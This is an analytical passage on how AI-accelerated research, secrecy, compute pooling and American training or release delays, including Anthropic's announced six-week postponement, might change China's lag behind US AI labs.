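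*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American compute advantage at nine to one and argues that it will increasingly turn into faster research. The effect could be large. Suppose AI researchers raised the yearly improvement in American methods from 3x to 10x, while Chinese methods kept improving 3x a year and Chinese labs copied nothing. If American compute grew 5x a year, China's lag would lengthen each year by (ln 10 − ln 3) / (ln 5 + ln 10) = 0.31 years, or almost four months.

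Copying would prevent most of this, as it does for any lead in methods, so the effect of AI researchers on the lag depends as much on secrecy as on chips. If a lab uses its best model internally for a long time before releasing it, the lab's research speeds up while competitors have less to copy.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. China had 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had 1.7 million, so a single Chinese project using all of China's chips would have had more compute than any American lab. But those chips are spread across countries and owners, and most are used for other work. Still, a national ratio of nine to one doesn't guarantee that an American lab could run nine times as many AI researchers as its largest Chinese competitor.

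### American delays

American labs could also shorten the lag by slowing down. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

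The delay will probably have little effect on the lag. If other American labs keep going, one of their models can set the frontier instead. Even if every American lab paused for six weeks and Chinese labs didn't, the lag would shrink by at most six weeks, too little to measure reliably. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay announcing the delay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably also require an agreement with China.

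A longer slowdown might shrink the American lead less than it seems. If American labs gave up half their compute and China kept all of its own, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would halve and the lead would shrink by about three months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese labs would have fewer American advances to follow. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

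Delaying the release of finished models would affect the gap differently from slowing research. If American labs kept each new model private for six more months, China's lag in public models would at first shrink by up to six months. But Chinese labs would also wait six months longer for new models to learn from. In ChinaTalk's view, the gap including unreleased models would probably hold steady and might widen.

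A long American pause would also help settle whether compute or imitation explains the lag. If Chinese labs depend mainly on their own compute, they would keep advancing and the lag would shrink by nearly the length of the pause. If they can only copy what American labs have already done, they would catch up with the last American models and then slow down.
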